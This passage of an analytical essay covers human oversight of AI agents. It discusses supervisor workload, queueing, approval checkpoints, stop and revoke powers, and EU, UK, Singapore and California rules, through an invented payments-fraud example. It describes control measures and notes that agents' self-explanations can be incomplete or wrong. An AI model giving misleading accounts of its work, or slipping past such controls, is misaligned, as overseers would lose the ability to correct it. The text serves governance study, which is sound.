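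*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator believes it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the operator fell short of the theoretical maximum. In its experiment, the two most common versions of the formula both overestimated how many robots a person could run.

Remote assistance for driverless cars offers a rough commercial comparison. CNBC reported in November 2023 that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2–4% of the time. By simple division, one assistant could serve 25 cars if each needed help 4% of the time, or 50 cars at 2%. Cruise assigned fewer cars to each assistant, which is appropriate if several cars can need help at once.

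Fan-out counts how many machines a person can keep working. Unlike a car that stops to ask for help, an agent can keep working while it makes a serious mistake, such as paying a fraudster. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with robots, which may close in on a target quickly while driving into a dead end. If nothing on the screen distinguishes good progress from bad, the formula will overestimate how many agents one person can supervise, however carefully the company measures the times.

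### Why queues grow when supervisors are busy

A company that hires exactly enough supervisors to cover the average workload will still have long queues, because work arrives unevenly and some checks take longer than others. A supervisor can't use idle time in the morning to check work that arrives in the afternoon, so each busy period leaves a backlog, which takes a long time to clear if she has little slack.

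If payments arrive at random and check times vary widely, the average wait for a single checker is the average check time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the day she is busy. If checks take four minutes on average, the average wait is about nine minutes when she is busy 70% of the time, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%. The six supervisors in the example would be busy for 95% of the day. Their payments would wait less than 76 minutes on average because they share one queue, but each supervisor would have only 20 minutes a day left for telephone calls, questions and breaks.

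Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the company needs eight or nine supervisors, not six. But the studies were of people who control vehicles, and the threshold may well differ for people who check documents.

Queues also affect how carefully people check. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a workflow in which each minute of checking delays every task waiting behind it. The reviewer sees a warning sign, which can be weak or strong, and decides whether the output is suspicious enough to check. When the queue is long, checking delays more tasks, which gives her a reason to let more doubtful outputs through. A company may therefore get weaker reviews on its busiest days even if everyone is conscientious.

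In extreme cases, the recorded time per item is too short for anyone to have read it. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program, not an AI agent, had picked out claims where the diagnosis did not match the treatments Cigna would pay for. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program sped up routine payments and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let parts of a proposed class action continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

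### Where to require approval

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. The checkpoints it lists are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and users' own limits, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Payments appear among its examples of irreversible actions. Read literally, the advice would send all 600 payments to the supervisor, which is why she had 42 seconds for each. The company might do better to put the checkpoint earlier. To redirect a payment, a fraudster must first get the supplier's bank details changed. If 15 suppliers a day change their details, the supervisor could spend ten minutes on each, telephone the supplier on a number from the original contract, and still have 270 minutes left for risky payments. She would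 see far fewer requests, and they would include the change that the fraud depends on.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes supervision as dividing limited attention among many agents. He argues for explicit rules on when an agent must stop and ask, based on whether the risk of letting it continue outweighs the disruption of interrupting someone. A company can base these rules on the action, as in the bank-details example, or on the system's confidence in its answer.

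Rules of the second sort depend on how well a system's uncertainty matches its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 600 payments a day, that would mean 235 reviews for the first system and 178 for the second. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not know that one system needed about a third more review.

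IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, decides what its AI agent may do with IT requests from its own staff. Dayos assessed each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

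The third question is unusual. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can do it at each decision point. Dayos asked this question before it gave the agent the work. IMDA's account doesn't include error rates, so we can't tell from it whether the arrangement catches more mistakes, but a company that asks can at least find out if its supervisors can't realistically do what is required of them.

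It also has to decide what happens to requests that nobody reaches. IMDA advises denying an action by default when supervisors are unavailable. If the payments company did this and insisted on four-minute checks, 495 payments would be waiting at the end of the first day. Suppliers would soon complain, but everyone would know that the company had too few supervisors. With 42-second approvals, the same shortage leads to missed errors, which may take months to surface.

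### What the supervisor has to know

More time won't help a supervisor who can't see the evidence. Suppose four of the 12 errors are frauds that can be detected only from the emails. Six supervisors with four minutes per payment but no access to the emails would miss all four frauds and 1.1 of the other errors, or 5.1 in total. One supervisor who checks the 105 riskiest payments and can read the emails would miss 4.2, if she can read them within her four minutes per payment.

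*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to reliably reduce the risks of an AI system. Passi and Singh also list four components of effective oversight, but they divide the subject differently.

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Nearest component in Passi and Singh | The payments supervisor |
|---|---|---|
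| Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference | Control and intervention | Can reject a payment but not pause the agent |
| Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation and the available actions | Knowledge and observation | Cannot see the emails |
| Self-control: the person can choose an action and follow it through, which requires sustained attention | None | Makes 600 decisions a day |
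| Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk | None | Wants to stop fraud, but also has a queue to clear |

Passi and Singh's list is more useful to software designers because it separates knowing how an agent tends to fail from seeing what it is doing now. They argue that builders have put most of their effort into ways to intervene, since a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. But controls such as a pause button help little if the supervisor can't tell when to use them.

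Sterz and colleagues cover more of the problems that can arise from the person and the job. An attentive supervisor with perfect information may still have a conflict of interest, as in their example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and watch for unfairness in the system that ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their conditions with research on how to make jobs motivating, which is relevant to both the supervisor's attention and intentions.

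Neither list includes time as a separate item. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an override button works only for a split second. Their conditions also require "sufficient" knowledge and power, but they deliberately don't specify how much, because a university admissions tool and a factory robot need different degrees of oversight. Nobody can therefore tell from the definition whether 42 seconds is enough. The company needs something like the detection test to find out.

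#### Short requests and independent evidence

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, with useful details such as the risk of the action or a confidence score, instead of presenting long logs or raw data. This is sensible because people cope badly with long records of an agent's work. But a short request leaves out most of the evidence, and in many systems the agent chooses what to include.

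If a forged email has deceived the agent, the summary shown to the payments supervisor might read "Supplier has changed banks; details updated; low risk". That is short and clear, but it repeats the fraudster's story. A confidence score from the same agent would probably be high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar objection to bare risk scores, because the reviewer must either redo the investigation or trust the score.

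Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh note that models' explanations of their reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and IMDA gives a similar warning. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

A request can be short and still contain independent evidence. The screen could show that the company had made 41 payments to the supplier's old account, that the new account had replaced it two days ago, and that the email asking for the change came from an address the supplier had never used before. These facts would come from the payment ledger and the mail server, so the agent's mistake couldn't distort them. The supervisor could read them in ten seconds. The source of the facts matters as well as their number, and IMDA's advice deals mostly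 with the number.

However, somebody has to know in advance which facts to show. Selecting them this way works for familiar kinds of fraud but less well for new kinds of error, so supervisors also need a way to open the full record when something looks odd.

In one of IMDA's examples, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, proposes a command that copies a database, with a plain-language explanation that the original will not change. Users who don't understand the command can't check the explanation against it and have to trust it, which is why IMDA also wants supervisors to have expertise in the work they are checking.

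Sterz and colleagues also discuss reducing anchoring by withholding an AI system's answer until the person has formed a view. This seems to help somewhat, although people like such systems less. Doing this 600 times a day would be impractical, but it might be worthwhile for 15 changes of bank details. The supervisor would get the account number from the supplier herself before seeing the one the agent had entered.

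### What the supervisor can do about an error

A supervisor may have authority in title only. To stop an agent's errors, they need specific powers, each with a different function.

- She can reject an action. This stops one payment, but the agent may propose it again tomorrow, perhaps to a colleague.
- She can pause the agent. This holds all its other payments while someone finds out whether the same fraudster has changed more accounts.
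- She can revoke its credentials, such as its login at the bank. This works even if the agent misreads or never receives an instruction to stop.
- She can demand a rerun, with the forged email removed, so that the agent doesn't build its next proposal on the same false information.
- She can escalate the case to someone with more time or expertise, and the payment waits until that person answers.
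- She can refuse the role, or give it up for the day, if she can't do the checks properly.

Revoking credentials belongs on the list because of Foster's argument about safety limits. Since nobody can verify in advance everything an agent might decide to do, he recommends enforcing the important limits in a smaller mechanism outside the agent that can block any action the agent proposes. He also wants people who delegate work to an agent to be able to grant it only some of their own permissions, and to revoke what they granted. For the payments agent, that could mean permission to pay existing accounts but not to add new ones.

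The power to refuse work is the least technical of a supervisor's needs and perhaps the easiest to forget. Without it, a supervisor whose workload doubles can only check faster. When she refuses work, the company also learns early that its staffing no longer fits the workload. But she can provide that notice only if refusing doesn't damage her career, which a written policy alone can't guarantee.

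Other powers can also exist on paper and be hard to use. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The supervisor's reject button is a real option, but the company can make it burdensome to use. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if she has to file a report every time she overrides the agent, she may approve things that she would otherwise have stopped. IMDA mentions requiring a written justification before a person either approves or rejects a high-risk action. Applying the rule to both decisions is important, because if only rejections needed a justification, she could save time by approving.

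### Responsibility without authority

The safety researchers David Woods and Richard Cook use the term "responsibility–authority double bind" for a situation in which people must answer for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think necessary to secure it. The payments supervisor faces this double bind. If she gives each payment four minutes, she clears 105 a day and fails to do the job her manager set. If she clears all 600, she will approve most of the errors, and her name will be on every approval. Because she can choose between these two failures, she may later appear to have had more control than she did.

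Frank Flemisch and colleagues developed a more general model in 2012 for vehicles in which a human and an automated system share control. It relates ability, authority, control and responsibility. Control means actually influencing what happens. Ability is having the means and skill to do that, and authority is having permission to. Responsibility is having to answer for what happens, which gives a person a motive to exercise control. In a well-designed system, nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use.

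If a partly automated car suddenly hands the steering back to a driver who has been reading, the driver has full authority and responsibility but for several seconds lacks the ability to act on them. The payments supervisor faces a similar mismatch all day. She has the authority to reject any payment, and the company holds her responsible for all 12 wrong ones, but on the illustrative curve she can identify only about three in ten of them, and fewer if some errors show only in the emails.

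The mismatch might also weaken her efforts. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. If responsibility motivates control, as Flemisch and colleagues suppose, then supervisors who feel their decisions make little difference may stop looking for errors they could catch. This is a guess, because the experiment measured feelings, not vigilance.

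A company can correct the mismatch by giving the supervisor more ability and authority, in this case five colleagues, access to the emails and a pause button. Or it can make her responsible for less. She might answer only for carefully checking the 105 riskiest payments, while a named manager answers for the decision to let the other 495 through. The second option costs almost nothing and stops no additional errors by itself, but it makes that decision the responsibility of someone who can hire another supervisor.

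## Legal duties to equip supervisors

The law probably doesn't oblige the payments company to give its supervisor more time, information or authority. Most such rules depend on what an agent decides and whom the decision affects, and they rarely cover paying invoices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the laws that govern them. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Screening job applicants is enough on its own to make an agent high-risk.

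Suppose the company also uses a recruitment agent that ranks 600 applications a day and proposes which to reject. One recruiter approves the results in the same 420 minutes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides the duty between the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

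- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

If the payments agent were high-risk, its supervisor would lack the last of these.

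The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows that the 2026 amendments did not change the wording on overseers.

A company can't avoid these duties by having a human make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. It adds that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. A company that built its own recruitment agent would therefore have to comply with both articles.

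### What the Act leaves undefined

Neither article sets a minimum time per review or a maximum number of agents per supervisor, so the recruiter can't tell from the text whether her 42 seconds per application is lawful. The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. The deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

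The Act can reasonably be read as requiring that supervisors have enough time, although it doesn't mention time. A person who has 42 seconds to read an application and compare it with the agent's ranking can hardly monitor the agent for malfunctions, and "support" could well include more colleagues. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, but that freedom concerns how the deployer carries out the provider's oversight measures, so it is a weak excuse for not carrying them out.

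The provider's instructions could therefore matter a great deal. If they specified that a reviewer needs four minutes per application, a deployer that allowed 42 seconds would not be following them. However, a provider that advertises how much labour its agent saves has little reason to write such an instruction.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more explicit about resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that model providers must give the people responsible for managing systemic risk the staff, money, information and computing power they need. The code doesn't set amounts either, but someone without access to information could at least cite the requirement to provide it.

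The Act also doesn't give supervisors a right to refuse the role. It does require that they be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, so the recruiter could set aside the agent's ranking and read an application herself. If she did this whenever 42 seconds wasn't enough, she would soon fall behind and have to explain the backlog to her manager. She could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches, but both are drastic steps for someone who wants fewer applications to review.

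Employers may not be giving these questions much thought. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to cite an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show that the recruiter reports to the head of personnel, but not whether she can stop the agent.

### When the duties begin

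The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

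Companies shouldn't count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on whether technical standards are ready. It also describes an exception for systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date, which fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent introduced in November 2027 could stay outside these rules for years, though providers update agents often and may find it hard to keep a design unchanged.

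Official guidance on these duties is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. In the draft, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. It had planned to develop those guidelines during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

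A technical standard on human oversight is also in draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was published on 7 August, with public comments open until 7 October. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. But this one may help the recruiter only indirectly. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is likely to cover the design of the stop button in more detail than the number of recruiters the company should employ.

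Some deployers will have to assess in writing how their system affects fundamental rights, including how they will carry out human oversight. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so it would probably not cover the invented company.

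### Whether the Act makes overseers easier to blame

In a book chapter that Leiden University (2026) summarises, the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. The time an overseer has to review decisions would presumably fall under working environment. Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. The requirements might also make overseers easier to blame when a decision goes wrong, turning them into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

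If the recruitment agent wrongly rejects every applicant who trained abroad and the recruiter approves the rejections, the provider can show that it supplied a stop button and a warning about automation bias. The company can produce the recruiter's training certificate and a document authorizing her to overrule the agent. This evidence that both companies complied is also evidence that she could have prevented the error, even if she had only 42 seconds to notice it.

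The Act places these duties on companies, and neither article imposes a duty or a penalty on the overseer. Before the Act, a company could put someone in charge of an agent without equipping her to oversee it. Once the rules apply, failing to equip her is the company's own breach, punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). *Better together*, a paper on oversight and fairness in the Act, describes the claim that assigning oversight to people supports accountability because AI systems can't themselves be liable, but finds that the Act only partly puts this into practice.

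The reply is right that the Act itself doesn't make overseers liable, but the Act also doesn't stop the company from dismissing the recruiter or the public from blaming her. Her protection depends largely on what regulators accept as "necessary" authority and support. If they accept certificates, the company can prove it complied while the recruiter is still blamed. If they check whether someone in her position could actually find the errors, for example by adding known mistakes to her queue, the same articles would protect her.

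### Do the rules fit agents that act in small steps?

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. As Nannini and colleagues explain, legislators chose to regulate AI systems in general so that the law wouldn't need a new definition each time the technology changed. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the May 2026 draft guidelines address agentic systems, but only to classify them. Uuk reports that in November 2026 an advisory body set up under the Act was still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics.

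Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles. They consider its approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

If the recruitment agent takes ten steps per application, such as looking up a qualification, writing to a referee and offering an interview time, it performs 6,000 actions a day. The recruiter would have 4.2 seconds to check each one. Most of the actions would be harmless individually, but the agent could still disadvantage a group of applicants by consistently offering them the least convenient interview times.

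*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can't solve this problem only by reacting to what an agent does. Approving every action removes the benefit of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. The paper proposes that the overseer also set rules, values and limits before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. In its example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group, who decides in advance which messages it must refer to her. The recruiter could likewise forbid the agent from rejecting anyone with the required licence, and have it stop if it rejects an unusually high share of applicants from one country.

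Baum and colleagues think this arguably counts as oversight under Article 14. The article requires measures that suit the system's level of autonomy, which leaves room for different methods. However, it also requires oversight while the system is in use, whereas the recruiter writes her rules before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues treat setting the rules, letting the agent act and inspecting the results as phases of one repeated cycle during the system's operation. This is convincing if she revises the rules every week, but much less so if the company writes them once at installation and never changes them.

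Other parts of the article fit agents less easily. Three of the five abilities it lists concern the system's "output", which an overseer must be able to interpret, avoid relying on too much, and override. This works well for a ranking but less well for a rejection email that the agent has already sent.

A supervisor who set rules in advance would need fewer minutes per action but more time to write rules and read records, as well as the authority to change the agent's instructions. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this approach can fail. In the recruiter's case, she might write a bad rule (specification), the software might represent a good one wrongly (translation), the agent might break it (compliance), or she might miss the violation when she checks (inspection).

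Nannini and colleagues take the stricter view that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, equipping the agent's supervisor better would not make it lawful.

### When data protection law counts a human as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A decision with real human involvement is not "solely" automated and falls outside this restriction, which gives companies a reason to equip supervisors.

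In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's group of data protection regulators, explained that a company can't avoid the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the agent's score would fail this test, however much time she had.

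The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the rule can apply even when a person acts on the score afterward.

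The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. As with the payments supervisor, a high approval rate could mean either that the recruiter approved the agent's work without checking it or that she checked carefully and the agent was good. A court would therefore also want to know what she read and whether she could have decided differently.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about it. In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office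 (ICO) said that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation and have the authority to go against it. It warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

The 2025 Act also gave companies less reason to involve a person in decisions. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information, UK companies can now automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A company that doesn't want to pay for proper review could remove the recruiter from routine decisions and keep a few people to handle complaints. The recruiter would at least no longer be answerable for decisions she had no time to check.

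### Two rules in California

California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of an equipped reviewer. In significant decisions about people, including hiring, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must notify the people affected and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

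The state's health insurance law is stricter, because it doesn't let an insurer choose automation instead. Since January 2025, it has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

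| Rule | Whom the organisation must equip | With what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers of high-risk systems | A system they can understand, override and stop; competence, training, authority and support | National market surveillance authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision-maker, if the decision is not to count as solely automated | Authority and competence to change the decision; all relevant data | National data protection authorities and courts |
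| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | A human decision-maker, on the same condition | Whatever makes involvement meaningful, including authority to disagree | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| California privacy regulations | A human reviewer, if the business wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions | Ability to interpret the output; relevant information; authority to change the decision | California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general |
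| California health insurance law | The clinician who decides on medical necessity | Relevant expertise; the patient's history and circumstances | State health insurance regulators |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, but a rule that specifies what the reviewer must consider can imply one. ProPublica reported that Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim it rejected, and nobody can consider a patient's medical history in that time. Under California's health insurance law, a regulator could therefore object to a medical necessity decision made at that speed without first deciding how many minutes would have been enough. The AI Act's phrase "necessary support" gives a regulator much less to measure against.

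## Writing down who is responsible before deployment

The law rarely specifies how much time or evidence a supervisor needs to check an agent's work, so the deployer has to decide this before the agent starts. Most organisations already assign responsibility in job descriptions, organisation charts and contracts. These documents can usually show that a payments supervisor was supposed to approve payments, but are less likely to show whether she was also supposed to notice that a supplier's new bank details came from a forged email, or whether anyone thought she would be able to notice.

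### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart, lists tasks down the side and people across the top. The person marked R (responsible) does the task, and the one marked A (accountable) answers for the result. Those marked C (consulted) give advice beforehand, and those marked I (informed) are told afterwards. The usual rule is one A per task, so nobody can assume someone else is in charge.

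The payments company's matrix might look like this:

| Task | Finance director | IT manager | Payments supervisor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's permissions | A | R | I | |
| Update suppliers' bank details | I | A | | R |
| Approve payments | I | | A and R | |

This matrix follows the rule but would do little to settle who was responsible for the fraud. The fraudster got in through the bank details, for which the IT manager is accountable, and the money left through an approval, for which the supervisor is accountable, so each can point to the other's A.

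The matrix also has no quantities in it, so it would look the same whether the supervisor approved six payments a day or 6,000. It doesn't show whether she can read the emails, either. A company that drew it up when the agent proposed 200 payments a day could still be using it at 600 without noticing anything wrong.

The agent's R is also awkward, because an agent can do a task but can't answer to a forum in Bovens's sense. The matrix doesn't show which forum the humans answer to either, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether she answers to the finance director, an auditor or both.

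A matrix still makes simple mistakes easy to spot. For example, if a row has no A, nobody is accountable for that task.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and that executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It also recommends policies that distinguish people's roles in different arrangements of humans and AI. Such a policy would require the company to say whether its supervisor is supposed to check every payment or only handle exceptions, which a matrix leaves open.

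ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers an organisation's whole system for managing AI. It requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities. Its controls include defined AI roles, a division of responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers and customers, and a process for reporting concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends that people be able to report confidentially or anonymously, with protection from reprisals.

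Organisations can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, so an outside auditor may look at these documents. The auditor checks whether the management system meets the standard but doesn't measure how many errors the supervisor catches. The standard requires the organisation to provide the resources its management system needs, so a persistent auditor could ask about staffing. But like NIST's framework, it doesn't set a number of minutes or payments for the supervisor's review, and the company could probably satisfy either with a responsibility matrix and a training course.

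### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework is also voluntary, but it deals specifically with agents. IMDA first published it in January 2026, released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated that version on 5 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new version distinguishes companies that run AI platforms from those that build systems or apps, and adds advice on monitoring how often and how quickly people override agents.

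#### Roles and contracts

IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide the work among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the procedure for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, while cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break them. Users attend training, follow the policies and report faults.

The payments supervisor fits best among the users, although she makes the last decision before money leaves the company. The duties listed for the other groups don't include making sure she has enough time. An example from PwC Singapore, whose agents draft sections of internal reports, comes closer to assigning that duty. Specialists there must check each draft before anyone relies on it, but a "use case owner" is accountable for having appropriate human oversight in place. If the payments company did the same, the finance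 director could be the owner. Both the director and the supervisor would then be responsible for a review that nobody could do properly.

IMDA advises deployers to set out obligations in their contracts with outside providers, particularly on security, performance and data protection. IMDA also says they should ask for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If a provider can't supply these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The payments company could require its provider to display the original email next to every change of bank details. That requirement might help the supervisor a great deal, but she isn't a party to the contract and couldn't enforce it if the provider never delivered the feature.

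#### Agent identities and delegations

IMDA also wants a central system to issue and track a unique identity for every agent, which others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie the identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", and record whether the agent was acting independently or on someone's behalf. An investigator could then establish which agent changed the bank details and under whose name.

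Two of those three options don't directly identify a person. If the log shows that the agent belonged to "accounts payable", the investigator still has to find out who in the department was responsible for it. If the agent belonged to another agent, somebody has to trace the chain of owners until they reach a human. The company could avoid this by recording a named person for every agent and updating the record when that person changes jobs.

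IMDA advises people who delegate authority to an agent to grant it no more than they have themselves, and to record what they granted. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, does this for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow.

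This is much more precise than a matrix because it identifies who authorised the agent, for which month and up to what amount. But it can't show that a payment within the limits was correct. A credential that allowed payments of up to $50,000 to suppliers on file would have let the $48,000 fraud through, because by then the fraudster's account was on file.

The framework also calls for deployers to train reviewers and audit their approvals. It doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum volume, or give reviewers a right to refuse.

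### The UK Senior Managers regime

The most developed precedent for recording who is responsible for what is Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It began with banks in 2016, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that Parliament put detailed requirements into law because confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Many people were frustrated that banks had failed while few senior bankers faced consequences, often because nobody could establish who had been in charge of what.

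Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes the parts of the business they answer for. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how the statements and reporting lines fit together. The map can reveal an activity that no statement covers, even if each statement looks sensible by itself. At the payments company, a map might have shown that the IT manager was responsible for the software that updates bank details but nobody was responsible for whether the details were correct.

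The regime wouldn't apply to the invented company, which only pays its own suppliers. At a bank, it would apply more to the supervisor's superiors than to her, because she wouldn't be a senior manager. However, the regime's basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, cover most bank staff.

#### The "reasonable steps" test

A regulator can take action against a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility only if it shows that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

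Senior managers can delegate work, but they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee what that person does. Under guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, the delegate's capacity matters as well as their competence and knowledge. A supervisor who has 420 minutes to do 2,400 minutes of checking plainly lacks capacity. Under a test like this, the finance director couldn't just tell an inquiry that the supervisor had been in charge of approvals, and would also have to explain why they thought she could do them.

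In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that it had outsourced. The platform failed badly, and many customers could not use their accounts normally. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a company that deploys one on its provider's word is in much the same position as TSB.

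#### Whether the regime works

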